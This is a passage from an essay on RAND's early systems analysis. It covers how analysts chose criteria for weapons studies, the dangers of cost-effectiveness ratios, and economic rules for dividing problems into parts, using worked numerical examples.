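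Watts much prefers this study to Paxson's, though he notes that another historian, David Jardini, thought it suffered just as badly from complexity. The 1950 study did have a better starting point. If the bombers were meant to prevent a war, the Air Force needed a fleet that Soviet leaders would expect to survive their attack and hit back, and the damage from a single American strike was a poor measure of that.

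But Lipp's group had the easier task because they did not have to name a system, whereas Paxson's client wanted to know what to buy. Declining to recommend a defense does not stop the government from building one, and by mid-1957 the United States had 58 battalions of antiaircraft missiles and 69 squadrons of all-weather interceptors. Lipp's group also offered no way to measure how well a force prevents war, so an analyst who accepted all of RM-28 would still have needed a criterion for choosing a bomber.

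### RAND's retreat from broad studies

RAND followed Paxson's report with a study of multiple strikes. It also attempted another full-scale analysis, a study of air defense led by Edward Barlow. Barlow's first design called for 54 component analyses, which his team later cut to seven. In March 1951, before the full report was ready, RAND (1951) set out the study's main assumptions and invited the Air Force to scrutinize them. If Paxson had done the same, he might have heard the objections about budgets and repeated strikes in time to use them.

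Hounshell counts Barlow's study as another failure because it did not produce a workable way to optimize air warfare as a whole. He writes that RAND's researchers kept running into what they called the "specification problem". They did not know exactly what they were optimizing, what they should be optimizing, or whether anyone could optimize something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. After Barlow's team finished in 1951, RAND decided to concentrate on important component problems where the gains might be large, and to attempt no more broad systems analyses in the field. According to Watts, the search for a mathematical science of war ended in 1952.

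The Air Force had rejected Paxson's bombers but liked his method. It was competing with the Navy for money and for control of the atomic mission, and many officers saw that a study full of calculations could help. This gave them a reason to value systems analysis whether or not it led to good decisions. In *What Is the Best System?*, RAND's economists had already attacked the use of such ratios, and some of them had doubts about systems analysis as a whole. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that systems analyses might do "more harm than good" in decisions about airplanes unless people used them under different conditions.

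According to Acquisition Talk's summary, Armen Alchian thought that an analysis works out what follows from its inputs and cannot by itself produce a decision. When the future is very uncertain, he thought, the Air Force should develop several weapons and choose among them later. He compared this to insurance and admitted that critics could call most of the weapons a waste of millions of dollars. In 1950 such a policy might have meant developing a turboprop alongside the jets until the budget and the future of the hydrogen bomb were clearer. Alchian did not claim to know how much variety was enough. He also allowed that a single binding choice is better for some problems, and it would make little sense to build several complete bomber fleets to keep one.

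RAND's narrower studies did much better. The most famous, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), grew out of a routine request for help in choosing sites for overseas bomber bases. According to Watts, the team changed its criterion during the work and came to judge each basing plan by whether enough bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack to strike back.

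## The rules the RAND economists proposed for choosing a criterion

The air base team found a better criterion partway through its work, but RAND's economists wanted analysts to choose a good one from the start, or at least avoid the worst ones. Six of the economists wrote *What Is the Best System?* in January 1951, ten months after Paxson finished his bomber study. They included Alchian, Hitch and Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. The paper, which Watts quotes at length, was meant partly to show that some popular criteria "will not discriminate between good systems and bad, except by accident".

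### Engineering criteria and the economic criterion

The economists criticized engineering criteria, which usually divide one physical quantity by another, as in damage per pound of aircraft lost. An economic criterion would count everything valuable that a country gains from a weapon and everything it gives up to have it. They gave two reasons why the two kinds of criteria usually lead to different choices. First, returns diminish, so nobody can keep doubling output by doubling one input while the others stay the same. Second, more than one input is scarce, so getting the most out of one means wasting the others.

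An invented example shows both effects. A farmer has one acre, wheat sells for $5 a bushel, and fertilizer costs $20 a bag.

| Bags used on the acre | Bushels of wheat | Bushels per bag | Value of wheat minus fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | $130 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | $140 |
| 3 | 39 | 13 | $135 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | $120 |

The farmer would use four bags to get the most wheat per acre, though the last one costs $20 and adds only $5 worth of wheat. He would use one bag to get the most wheat per bag, and pass up a second that would have added $30 worth. He makes the most money with two. Maximizing either physical ratio means economizing on one input as if the other were free.

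The farmer can find the right answer because wheat and fertilizer both have prices. For weapons, the economists had no measure of social utility, meaning overall value to the country, but they suggested thinking of it as two parts:

social utility = value of the objectives achieved − value of what the country gives up

They took the idea from separation of variables, a technique for solving differential equations. In a bombing study, the number of Soviet targets destroyed might represent the first part and dollars the second. Both are rough substitutes, because the political goals of a war are seldom stated in numbers and dollars leave out the lives of the aircrews. Like Paxson, analysts also generally ignored the value of bombers that survived the first strike.

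The split also assumes that a gain has the same value whatever the country has given up, which is often false in war. Destroying fifty enemy bombers is worth more to a country that has lost most of its air defenses than to one that has lost none.

### Gains minus costs

McKean told an audience in 1953 that the right criterion seemed to be gains minus costs, and warned against gains divided by costs. In their 1960 book *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, he and Hitch explained that military analysts can seldom use gains minus costs, because there is no accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from targets destroyed. Dividing is easier, since an analyst can calculate targets destroyed per dollar without deciding what a target is worth.

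In 1964, McKean gave an example of how maximizing the ratio of targets destroyed to cost can go wrong. One bombing system, already on hand and fairly simple to maintain, would destroy 10 targets and cost $1 billion. Another would destroy 200 targets and cost $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, so an analyst using this ratio will recommend the first. McKean objected that this choice might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

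Subtracting cost from value takes account of how much each target is worth, which the ratio leaves out. Suppose that destroying a target is worth v billion dollars. The net value, in billions of dollars, is then 10v − 1 for the old system and 200v − 50 for the new one. The new system is better if the extra 190 targets are worth more than the extra $49 billion, or about $260 million each. If a target is worth less than $100 million, neither system is worth its cost. The old system is the best choice only if a target is worth between $100 million and about $260 million.

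Nobody at RAND could say exactly what destroying a target was worth, but this calculation only requires the government to decide whether it is worth more or less than $260 million. The calculation does assume that every target has the same value, and McKean's objection suggests otherwise. Destroying ten targets might neither deter nor defeat an enemy, and so be worth very little, while destroying two hundred might do both.

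The ratio would have been a good guide if the Air Force could have bought more of the old system at the same price. Fifty billion dollars would then have bought enough weapons to destroy 500 targets. But McKean's old system was a stock of existing weapons, and the Air Force could not expect to get fifty times as many on the same terms. A ratio is safest where people can expand or shrink each option without changing its return per dollar, or where every option has the same budget.

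Ratios also need a measure with a true zero. Watts describes a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who pointed out that some scales support only some kinds of arithmetic. On the Fahrenheit scale, 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is arbitrary. The same problem arises when experts grade weapons. Suppose they give weapon A a 2 and weapon B a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the weapons cost $1 billion and $4 billion. A has the better ratio of score to cost, 2 against 1.5. If the experts had numbered the same ten grades from 0 to 9, the weapons would score 1 and 5, and B would have the better ratio, 1.25 against 1.

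### Fixing the budget or the objective

When analysts cannot subtract costs from gains, they can fix the budget and look for the option that achieves the most, or fix the objective and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, called this "pure efficiency". Either method keeps the scale from varying, which was the problem with McKean's ratio.

But somebody has to choose the level of the budget or the objective. With a budget of $1 billion, the Air Force can afford only the old bombing system. With $50 billion, it can buy the new one and destroy twenty times as many targets. The old system is the cheapest way to destroy ten targets but cannot destroy two hundred. In this example, whoever sets the budget or the objective has already chosen the system, so the analyst adds nothing.

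A badly chosen level can also hide a good option. Suppose a third system would destroy 150 targets for $20 billion. An analyst told that the system must destroy 200 would reject it and recommend spending $50 billion. The government would not learn that the last 50 targets cost an extra $30 billion, or $600 million each, compared with an average of about $133 million for the first 150. It might well have settled for 150 if it had known.

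Wildavsky argued that whether an objective is desirable may depend on what it costs. An analyst who considers this changes the objective to suit the resources available, which Wildavsky called "mixed efficiency". This is often sensible, but it gives the analyst a say in what the government should want. A more modest approach is to repeat the study at several levels of the objective, much as Paxson could have done with budgets, and let officials choose.

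### McKean's list of errors

McKean's *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* (1957) discussed common mistakes in criteria and how to guard against them. He and Hitch named four in their 1960 book, and by 1964 his list had grown to eight. The list began with ignoring scale, followed by setting the wrong objective or the wrong amount of it.

The wrong objective is often too narrow. In his 1953 lecture, McKean imagined oil companies comparing ways to store petroleum products. They could look for the cheapest method that keeps the gum content below some limit, but they would have to decide whether to measure the gum after two months or six. Sediment, color and ash content may matter too, and McKean thought an expert could easily name a dozen variables. A storage method that keeps gum low for two months could still ruin the product for a customer who stores it longer.

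Analysts ignore uncertainty when they judge every option in only one expected future. Suppose weapon A would destroy 100 targets in the expected war and 10 in a different war, while weapon B would destroy 80 and 70. An analyst who considers only the expected war will choose A. But if the expected war has a 60 percent chance of happening and the other war a 40 percent chance, A destroys an average of 64 targets and B an average of 76. A has the higher average only if the expected war is more than 75 percent likely. Even then, a cautious government might prefer B to avoid the risk of destroying only 10.

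Alchian would have approved of this caution. As Acquisition Talk quotes him, decision-makers facing uncertainty should look for a "good" probability distribution of outcomes instead of simply maximizing. But people at RAND disagreed about how to get one. Alchian favored developing several weapons and denied that making one weapon flexible was a substitute. Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND outline, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, instead called for inventing strong, flexible systems that would work in many contingencies. His approach avoids paying for weapons that turn out to be useless, but it leaves no alternative if the one flexible system has a flaw that nobody noticed.

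McKean's list also included effects on other operations, such as those the delivery manager missed. Watts suggests that Paxson's study left out one such effect when it favored turboprops, because choosing them would have kept the Air Force from adopting the jet technology it still relies on. The loss may have been small, since the Air Force was buying jet fighters anyway.

The next mistake was using the wrong concept of cost. Hoag explained in *The Relevance of Costs in Operations Research* (1956) that the right concept depends on what people can still change. If a commander has twelve patrol planes tonight and only one job for them, their purchase price is irrelevant. If he has two jobs, the cost of sending a plane on one is whatever it could have done on the other. But someone planning five years ahead can still choose different planes, bases or crews, and needs money as a common measure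 to compare them.

Hitch suspected that analysts made more mistakes by avoiding money as a measure than by using it. Many scientists and engineers were uneasy with it and preferred something they could picture, such as man-hours or tons of steel. Analysts who did use money could still count the wrong spending. Majone (1977), in *Pitfalls of Analysis and the Analysis of Pitfalls*, complained that systems analysts often took "cost" to mean money already spent, which no later decision can recover.

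Ignoring time means treating results as equal no matter when they arrive. Two bomber fleets might each cost $10 billion and be able to destroy 100 targets, but one could be ready in 1954 and the other in 1958. If war is most likely in 1955, the second fleet is worth much less.

McKean called a test overdetermined if it requires more than any option can provide. The usual example is "the most destruction for the least money". Of his two bombing systems, the new one destroys more and the old one costs less, so neither passes. Such a test works only if one option dominates the others, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. A chapter in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a collection that grew out of RAND's courses for officers and officials, uses the choice of an aircraft engine to discuss both overspecified criteria and dominance.

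The last error on the list was applying a good criterion to the wrong problem. The Air Force's original question to Wohlstetter could have led to this. Congress had authorized $1.5 billion for overseas air bases in fiscal 1952, and the Air Force wanted to know which locations had the best terrain, climate and so on. Those are reasonable criteria for choosing between overseas sites, but they don't help decide whether the bombers should operate from overseas at all, a question that turned out to matter far more.

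### Why analysts chose badly

In his comment on Koopman's address, Hitch asked why mistakes about criteria were so common. His immediate answer was that analysts had no body of theory to guide them. He found this excusable in a new field, but he was disturbed that most practitioners did not want to develop a theory. He suspected that they thought discussing values was "not science" and therefore not quite respectable. Their journals published articles on mathematical techniques borrowed from other disciplines, along with case studies whose criteria the analysts seemed to have picked without much thought.

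Analysts who looked beyond the first criterion that occurred to them often fell into one of two habits that Koopman had named. "Authorititis" was letting the client choose the criterion. Hitch compared this to letting the client define the scientific problem, which no self-respecting scientist would allow in a familiar field. "Mechanitis" was using machines as a substitute for hard thinking. The analyst wrote down every measure of merit and every measure of effort he could think of, combined them in various ways, and had the computer find the best option for each combination.

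The analyst might then recommend whichever option won most often. Hitch called this "misplaced democracy", because it assumes that all criteria are equally good. A majority can also come from counting nearly the same criterion several times, as with Paxson's three rankings. Or the analyst might hand all the results to the client, who would then have to choose between several plausible answers while knowing even less than the analyst about what the criteria implied.

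McKean was somewhat more willing to leave the choice to the client. He agreed that the analyst should usually select the criterion, and said that nobody would hand him one "on a platter". But sometimes neither the analyst nor the client can settle on a single objective. The analyst can then describe what each option offers and what it costs, as consumer magazines do for television sets, and let the client choose.

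Hitch preferred to look for a common measure, and he was probably right about submarine screens. His comparison with science is less persuasive when the measures involve lives or political aims. An analyst may know better than a general how to estimate the losses from an attack, but this does not qualify him to decide how many deaths a target is worth. In such cases, showing the client the alternatives may be the honest thing to do, provided the analyst explains what each measure leaves out.

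Hitch wrote that analysts lacked the theory to choose optimal criteria but often knew enough "to distinguish the good from the very bad". McKean's list gives this claim some support. A reviewer does not need to know what destruction is worth to see that "the most destruction for the least money" is not a usable test. A reviewer can also notice that a study used old purchase prices, considered only one budget or left out dates. Finding the wrong objective or the wrong problem is harder because the reviewer needs to know what the client actually wants. A criterion that passes every check may still be mediocre, and several that pass may lead to different choices of weapon.

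### How far analysts can discipline judgment

Four years later, Hitch (1960) made the more ambitious argument, in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, that there is no essential difference between means and ends. To a patrol pilot, for example, sinking a submarine is an end. His admiral regards it as a means of getting cargo across the ocean, and the government regards the cargo as a means of winning the war. An analyst can therefore examine an objective much as he would a weapon, by asking what it is for and whether something else would serve that purpose better.

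Hitch added that analysts may often be unable to help with low-level problems unless they also help with higher ones. He warned them against dogma and against hoping that some authority or outside source would supply the objectives. His method works well in the middle of the chain of objectives, where each one serves a fairly clear higher purpose. It is harder to apply near the top. Citizens may want to win a war for different reasons and disagree about what they would sacrifice for it, and further analysis will not necessarily lead them to agree.

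James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became secretary of defense, was less optimistic. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he wrote that nobody had yet devised adequate measures for most higher-order problems. Even if the measures improved, he expected their "irreducibly subjective element" to remain substantial. He said this in a footnote without arguing for it there, but the paper does describe how the subjective part can distort a study.

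Analysts can usually express costs in money, but the benefits may be numerous and have no common unit, so pricing them requires arbitrary judgments. Schlesinger thought a study that began as a comparison of costs and benefits could therefore end up as a crude comparison of costs. Analysts would then favor the cheapest option and give too little weight to benefits that were hard to price, or to how well the option could adapt to surprises. He acknowledged that governments also waste money on badly defined objectives, and perhaps waste more that way overall, but he saw no reason to expect the two errors to cancel in any particular decision.

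He also doubted that better staff would solve the problem, because the most damaging bias came from people who sincerely believed they were right. Agencies chose data that supported their positions, and their superiors tended to ask hard questions only when they disliked the conclusions. Sometimes the agencies with the most doubtful premises were the most skilled with the new quantitative tools. Critics with different biases could expose one another's mistakes, but biases often reinforced each other.

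Politicians instead judged proposals by how voters and pressure groups would respond. Schlesinger told of a farmer who turned down a technique for raising his output by 10 percent because he was already farming only half as well as he knew how. Similarly, Schlesinger thought, governments often knew how to save money but had political reasons not to. He still expected the errors due to the methods of systems analysis to be small compared with its enormous potential benefits.

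Watts takes the most pessimistic view of rules. He argues that nobody knows a general method for choosing criteria and that there may not be one. He admits that he cannot prove that none exists, as mathematicians have proved that no method can trisect every angle with ruler and compass. He relies instead on cases. He begins with the U-boat war, the bombing of Germany, and RAND's early work on air defense and bombers, and later adds the economic rise of the West, gross domestic product, and the Pentagon's comparisons of American and Soviet strength. The appropriate criteria had little in common. In the Atlantic, one might compare merchant ships lost with U-boats sunk, while in the air war before the Normandy landings it mattered more whether the Allies had daylight air superiority.

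Watts concedes that he did not choose these cases at random and may have left out some that would count against him. He argues that he only has to show that some cases need very different criteria, so finding others with similar criteria would not refute him. This argument holds against anyone who hopes for a single criterion that works everywhere. Hitch and McKean had already rejected that idea in 1960, when they wrote that "there is no all-purpose criterion".

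But the reply does not rule out a general method, because one method can give different results in different cases. An analyst who always asked what the next level up was trying to achieve would choose cargo delivered as the criterion for a submarine screen and something quite different for a bomber. Testing whether such a procedure helps would require comparing studies that followed it with studies that did not, including routine, forgotten ones. Watts mostly examines famous and difficult problems, where any method would probably struggle.

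He had also served twice in Marshall's office, and he credits Marshall, a co-author of the 1951 paper, with prompting his study. These ties gave him access to documents and recollections that few others had, but they make his agreement with RAND's economists less independent. His evidence shows that experienced analysts have continued to find the choice difficult for more than sixty years, but the stronger claim that no method could ever make the choice remains a conjecture.

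Majone offered a more practical view, between Hitch's hopes and Watts's doubts. He compared systems analysis to a craft, in which good work comes from long experience with tools and materials rather than from following steps mechanically. Craftsmen still have standards, and much of their skill lies in knowing the pitfalls, by which he meant plausible errors that destroy a conclusion. One of his examples was treating the ratio of benefits to costs as valid in all circumstances. He thought a field's maturity showed in how well its members recognized their common pitfalls. Systems analysts especially needed to discuss theirs, since they could seldom check their conclusions directly and had few professional controls on quality.

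Wohlstetter's air base study fits this description better than it fits a formula or unaided intuition. His team compared four arrangements for bombers due to be in service from 1956 to 1961. The bombers could operate from advanced overseas bases, operate from overseas bases farther back, or fly from the United States and refuel either in the air or on the ground at overseas staging bases. The team judged both kinds of overseas operating base too vulnerable to a Soviet attack.

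If the team had cared only about protecting bases, it would have chosen refueling in the air. This could extend the combat radius of a B-47 from 1,750 nautical miles to 5,200, but at about ten times the basing cost. On any realistic budget, the Air Force could have kept far fewer bombers, and its total striking power would have dropped drastically. The team recommended staging bases, which exposed fewer bombers to attack than the overseas plans did and left more money for bombers.

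The team gave the Air Force about 92 briefings during the work, and its members gradually learned that four distances mattered most: from a base to the targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defenses, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. They separated the costs that depended on these distances from those that depended on the local site, such as weather, terrain and the availability of builders, so that they could compare whole basing plans without first choosing every site.

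## When the parts of a problem can be analyzed separately

The air base team could safely postpone choosing individual sites. Not every way of dividing a problem is as safe, and economists had some theory for judging which ones are. In 1953 Hitch wrote that economics was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore how criteria at lower and higher levels fit together. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, which quotes him, applied the same theory to the army later that year.

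### Equal marginal returns

The theory begins with a scarce resource that several activities could use. The marginal return of an activity is the extra result it gets from one more unit of the resource. Hitch's "Golden Rule" is to divide the resource so that every activity has the same marginal return. *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (Marshall, 1953) proves the theorem behind the rule for a simple case and refers readers to a paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow for a more general case.

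Two departments whose results add up are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose one more unit is worth f to the first department and g to the second, and g is larger. If the center moves a small amount h from the first to the second, the total rises by about h × (g − f). So a split is not the best if the marginal returns differ, unless the department with the lower return has nothing left to give up. The encyclopedia article *Economics of Defense* applies the same reasoning to military budgets, where a transfer raises total output whenever the output gained exceeds the output lost.

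Once the two departments' returns are equal, no other split does better, provided that returns diminish, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. If both returns equal m and the center moves d units from the first department to the second, the first loses at least d × m, because each unit it gives up was worth at least m. The second gains at most d × m, so the total cannot rise.

Suppose we divide 10 units between two departments. The first produces 10√x from x units, and the second produces 20√y from y units. Their marginal returns are 5/√x and 10/√y.

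| Units for each department | Marginal return in the first | Marginal return in the second | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 67.1 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.50 | 4.08 | 69.0 |
| 3 and 7 | 2.89 | 3.78 | 70.2 |
| 2 and 8 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 70.7 |
| 1 and 9 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 70.0 |

The best split is 2 and 8, where both parts have a marginal return of about 3.54. This is the resource's shadow price, the value that one more unit would add to the whole.

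The center can use this price to let the departments decide for themselves. If it charges each 3.54 a unit, the first department's result minus its charge is 6.5 with one unit, 7.1 with two and 6.7 with three, so that department will ask for two. The second will ask for eight by the same reasoning, and neither needs to know anything about the other.

The center doesn't need to know the formulas either. If it tried a price of 3, the departments would ask for 2.8 and 11.1 units, more than are available, so it would raise the price. If it tried 4, about 2.2 units would go unused, so it would lower the price. Problems like this are separable, because the parts affect the total independently except for the resource they share.

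Planners can also exchange this information in the other direction. Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, began with a national plan written as a single linear program, in which the planner maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. They split it between a center and several sectors. The center assigns resources, each sector solves its own problem, and the sectors report shadow prices, which the center uses to see where more resources would help most. Kornai and Liptak treated this as a game between the center and the sectors, and proved that under certain regularity conditions the value of the game equals the best result of the original plan. They computed this value with fictitious play, a procedure in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's past moves.

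Their result shows that a center can reach the overall best without collecting every detail. But the sectors have to report their shadow prices accurately, and in a real organization they may have reasons not to. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) described incentive problems of this kind in the Pentagon. Contractors and military services had little incentive to estimate the cost of new weapons realistically. A service that gave up a project could not be sure of getting to spend the money on something better, so it tended to hold on to large programs with low marginal value. The commands that used people and supplies generally did not pay for them, and Enthoven and Rowen wrote that personnel were "either free or unobtainable", meaning that commands faced a price that was either zero or too high for anyone to pay.

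### Increasing returns

The second half of the proof fails if returns increase. Suppose two research teams share 10 units and each team's result is the square of what it gets. This might happen if a team accomplishes little until it has many kinds of specialist. An even split gives each team a marginal return of 10, which satisfies the rule, but the total is only 50, the lowest of any split. Giving everything to one team would produce 100.

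This is why Hitch (1960), in *The Uses of Economics*, thought that watching for increasing returns helped economists tell which simplifications they could safely make. If returns don't increase over wide ranges, an analyst can calculate the effects of a few small changes to one option and skip hundreds of others. But if they do increase, an analyst who looks only at small changes may see no sign of a much better option that differs greatly from the first.

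Sometimes a different criterion removes the problem. Enthoven and Rowen pointed out that in the usual models, sending more bombers overwhelms the defenses, so the number that get through shows increasing returns. But the physical damage added by each extra bomber that gets through falls off strongly, so total damage is likely to show diminishing returns to the number sent. An analyst could therefore use the ordinary rule by judging the force on damage rather than on the number of bombers that get through. Enthoven and Rowen added that increasing returns might reappear under a still higher-level criterion, because an enemy might fear losing his last few cities more than losing the first few.

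### Charging for spillovers

Now suppose the first department's work gets in the way of the second's. Each unit the first uses lowers the second's result by 1 for every unit the second has, so the total is

10√x + 20√y − xy

The old split of 2 and 8 loses 16 to this interference and is worth 54.7. Closing the first department and giving all 10 units to the second would be worth 63.2. The best split gives the first department about 0.15 units and the second about 9.85, and is worth 65.2.

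The equal-return rule still works if the marginal return includes the spillover. At the best split, another unit would add 12.88 to the first department's result but take 9.85 from the second's, a net gain of about 3.0. Another unit for the second department would add 3.19 and lose 0.15 to interference, also a net gain of about 3.0. So the center could charge both departments about 3.0 a unit and charge the first an extra 9.85. The first would then choose 0.15 units on its own. The second needs no extra charge because the interference already lowers its own result.

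But the extra charge of 9.85 equals the number of units the second department has in the final answer. To calculate the charge, the center must know what both departments can do and how one interferes with the other, and with that knowledge it could work out the split directly. Enthoven and Rowen reached the same conclusion about a coordinator who uses taxes and subsidies to correct effects of this kind. In principle he could find the right taxes and subsidies by trying endless combinations, but they saw little practical value in that. Trial and error can also settle on the wrong split. In this example, 8.9 and 1.1 is better than any split close to it, but it is worth only 41.0.

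Even a rough charge would help a lot. Suppose the center charged the first department 8 a unit, because the second had 8 units before anyone noticed the interference, and then adjusted the basic price until the departments used all 10 units. The total would be 65.1, almost the maximum. Even a charge of 5, about half the right amount, would give 64.4. So the center can be quite wrong about the size of the spillover, as long as it knows the spillover exists, which it can't learn from the first department's own accounts.

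This helps explain why McKean did not want soldiers to buy hand grenades from their clothing allowance. A soldier who economizes on grenades keeps the savings but shares the danger with the rest of his unit. Charging him the true manufacturing cost would not solve this, because that cost leaves out the grenade's value to the others. McKean thought the result depended on how much purchasing power each user received as well as on the prices.

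Weapons can affect one another in the same way. *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness* (Walsh, 1957) examined the common practice of comparing the components of a defense system by their cost per enemy "kill". This measure seemed suitable in many situations where the components did not affect one another. When they did, it could mislead unless the analyst calculated it from the whole defense, and Walsh's simplified model of an attack indicated that it often misled.

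In an invented example, two weapons each cost $10 million. The first shoots down 20 bombers, at $500,000 each. The second shoots down 15, at about $670,000 each, but it also forces the remaining bombers to fly higher, where missiles the country already owns shoot down 10 more. The second weapon therefore adds 25 kills in all, at $400,000 each. An analyst who credits each weapon only with its own kills will wrongly buy the first, which is much the same mistake that made the merchant ships' guns look useless.

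### Where to divide the problem

In the two-department example, a simpler remedy than a charge is for the center to give the departments budgets of 0.15 and 9.85 and let each do its best. This works because the spillover depends only on how much the first department does. If a department can do its work in several ways, some of which interfere more than others, a budget alone may not be enough.

Enthoven and Rowen described this as the difference between interactions among outputs and interactions involving inputs. American bombers were more useful if they had reliable warning of an attack, however the warning system produced it, so this was an interaction between outputs. The center has to allow for such an interaction when it divides the money, but the managers of the two systems can then work separately, each taking the other's performance as given.

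The location of the bombers also affected the warning system. It determined how many planes an enemy would have to send to destroy them, and a large raid is easier to detect than a small one. The warning system's effectiveness therefore depended on how the bomber commander used his resources as well as on how strong his force was. If he chose bases only to suit the bombers, he might make raids much harder to detect for only a small gain to his own force. The center could correct this by helping to choose the bases, but it would then need to understand both systems in detail.

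These connections depend partly on how analysts divide the problem. Enthoven and Rowen criticized the defense budget of the time for being divided into personnel, equipment and construction instead of missions such as air defense. A board that divided the aircraft budget had to choose among bombers, tankers, transports and fighters. To choose well, it needed to know what another bomber would add to the bomber force, what another fighter would add to air defense, and what each of those improvements would add to national security. But a different committee made decisions about bases, so the country could end up with plenty of money for bombers and none for the shelters they needed to survive an attack.

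Enthoven and Rowen recommended dividing the problem by mission, because a bomber and its base affect each other much more than the bomber force and the air defenses do. The remaining interactions, between missions, would be weaker, and more of them would be between outputs. They also suggested that when one force supports another, as planes support infantry, the force that benefits should be able to buy the support and have to pay for it. The infantry would then weigh air support against its other needs. These suggestions only reduce the interactions, and Enthoven and Rowen acknowledged that offense and defense would still affect each other.

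Herbert Simon gave a general account of systems with this structure in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the connections between its parts are weak compared with those inside them, though not negligible. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach nearly the same temperature, but the rooms take longer to even out. An analyst can therefore predict the temperatures in one room over the next hour almost without considering the other rooms. To predict them over the next few days, the analyst has to take the other rooms into account, but needs only the average temperature of each.

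So a division of a system that is safe for a short forecast may not be safe for a long one. Simon was describing how systems behave over time rather than how to choose the best option, but weak connections help with choices too. If the spillover in the two-department example is c × xy, we can calculate how much the total loses when everyone ignores it and keeps the old split of 2 and 8.

| Size of the spillover, c | Total with the old split | Loss compared with the best split |
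|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.55 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 69.1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 54.7 | 10.5 |

When the spillover is small, making it ten times larger makes the loss from ignoring it about a hundred times larger. An analyst can therefore ignore many slight connections without much harm, but has good reason to check that they really are slight. Many small spillovers in the same direction can also add up to a large one.

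### Correcting one part when others stay wrong

Analyzing a part separately may mislead, even if its own prices are correct, when something connected to it has a wrong price. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an overall optimum cannot be met, meeting the others is, in general, no longer best.

Suppose a bus trip costs a city $3 to provide. The same trip by car costs the driver $2 and imposes another $2 in delays on other drivers, which he doesn't pay for. If the city charges the full $3 for the bus, a commuter who likes the two equally well will drive, at a total cost of $4. If it charges $1.50, he will take the bus, at a total cost of $3. Charging full cost for the bus would be right if drivers also paid the full cost of their trips, but since they don't, the city does better by charging less.

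This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to improve an organization one department at a time. A department that starts paying the true cost of its supplies may switch to something that another department provides too cheaply. Lipsey and Lancaster did not show that partial reforms usually fail, and the correction may be unimportant where the connection is weak. Free parking downtown is no reason to change how the city's libraries spend their money if nobody chooses between the libraries and the bus. But the analyst has to find out which connections matter. The right size of the bus subsidy, for example, depends on how many drivers would switch.

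### Opponents who can shift their effort

An opponent can connect parts of a problem that are otherwise independent. Danskin (1966), in *On Suboptimization*, studied problems in which the results of the parts add up. If only one person is choosing, they can solve the parts separately for each possible division of the resources and then pick the best division. Danskin showed that this method also works for a game in which each side has a fixed strategy that is best against the other's. The method can fail in a max-min problem, in which one side commits first and the other sees that choice before responding.

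In Danskin's example, the first player divides one unit of resources among three activities, and the opponent then divides a unit of his own to reduce the results. When Danskin solved the whole problem, the first player put 0.465 into the first activity, nothing into the second and 0.535 into the third. The opponent put 0.615 against the first and 0.385 against the third. Danskin then analyzed the first two activities separately, giving the first player 0.465 and the opponent 0.615, the same totals they had used there before. The first player's best choice was now to put 0.434 into the first activity and 0.031 into the second, which had received nothing before.

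The answers differ because the opponent in the smaller problem has to spend exactly 0.615 on those two activities, while in the full problem he can move resources to or from the third as soon as he sees an advantage in doing so.

A simpler invented case shows how analyzing the parts separately can go badly wrong. A raider can see the guards at three depots and attacks wherever he will do the most damage. The defender spreads the guards so that the depots are almost equally unattractive, and the raider chooses the third. An analyst who studies only the first two depots may notice that nobody raids them and recommend removing their guards. If the defender does so, the raider will attack one of those two instead.

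Danskin concluded that where there is conflict, solving the parts of a problem one at a time is not guaranteed to solve the whole. His example proves that the method can fail, but not how often it fails or how serious the failures usually are. Some contests are self-contained enough to study alone. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* gives the examples of enciphering tactical messages and of firing missiles at random intervals so that the enemy cannot predict when the silo lids will be open.

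In other contests, an opponent may respond to a change in one area by acting in another. Enthoven and Rowen considered what the Soviet Union might do if the United States built radars that the Soviets could not jam. It might use decoys, arm its bombers with missiles, shelter the bombers better on the ground, or build more long-range missiles instead. Each response could weaken the United States in a different and perhaps distant area. Even an accurate test of the new radar against existing jammers would not show these effects.

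### Combining separate answers

Analysts who have studied two parts separately still have to put the answers together. Hitch warned against blending the best submarine screen for attack with the best one for defense. He thought this was as bad as calculating the average of a quantity that depends on two things by using the average of each. For example, a rectangular field that is equally likely to be 1 by 9 or 9 by 1 always has an area of 9. But its length and width both average 5, which would suggest an area of 25, even though the field is never 5 by 5.

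Enthoven and Rowen were more willing to begin with one purpose. They thought that if one purpose matters much more than the others, analysts can often design for it alone and then make small adjustments. A design that is excellent for one purpose can usually be changed to serve the others much better while serving the first only slightly worse. This avoids Hitch's objection, because the analyst changes one workable design and checks each change against all the purposes, instead of averaging two designs. This approach would not help much if the best design for the other purposes were completely different.

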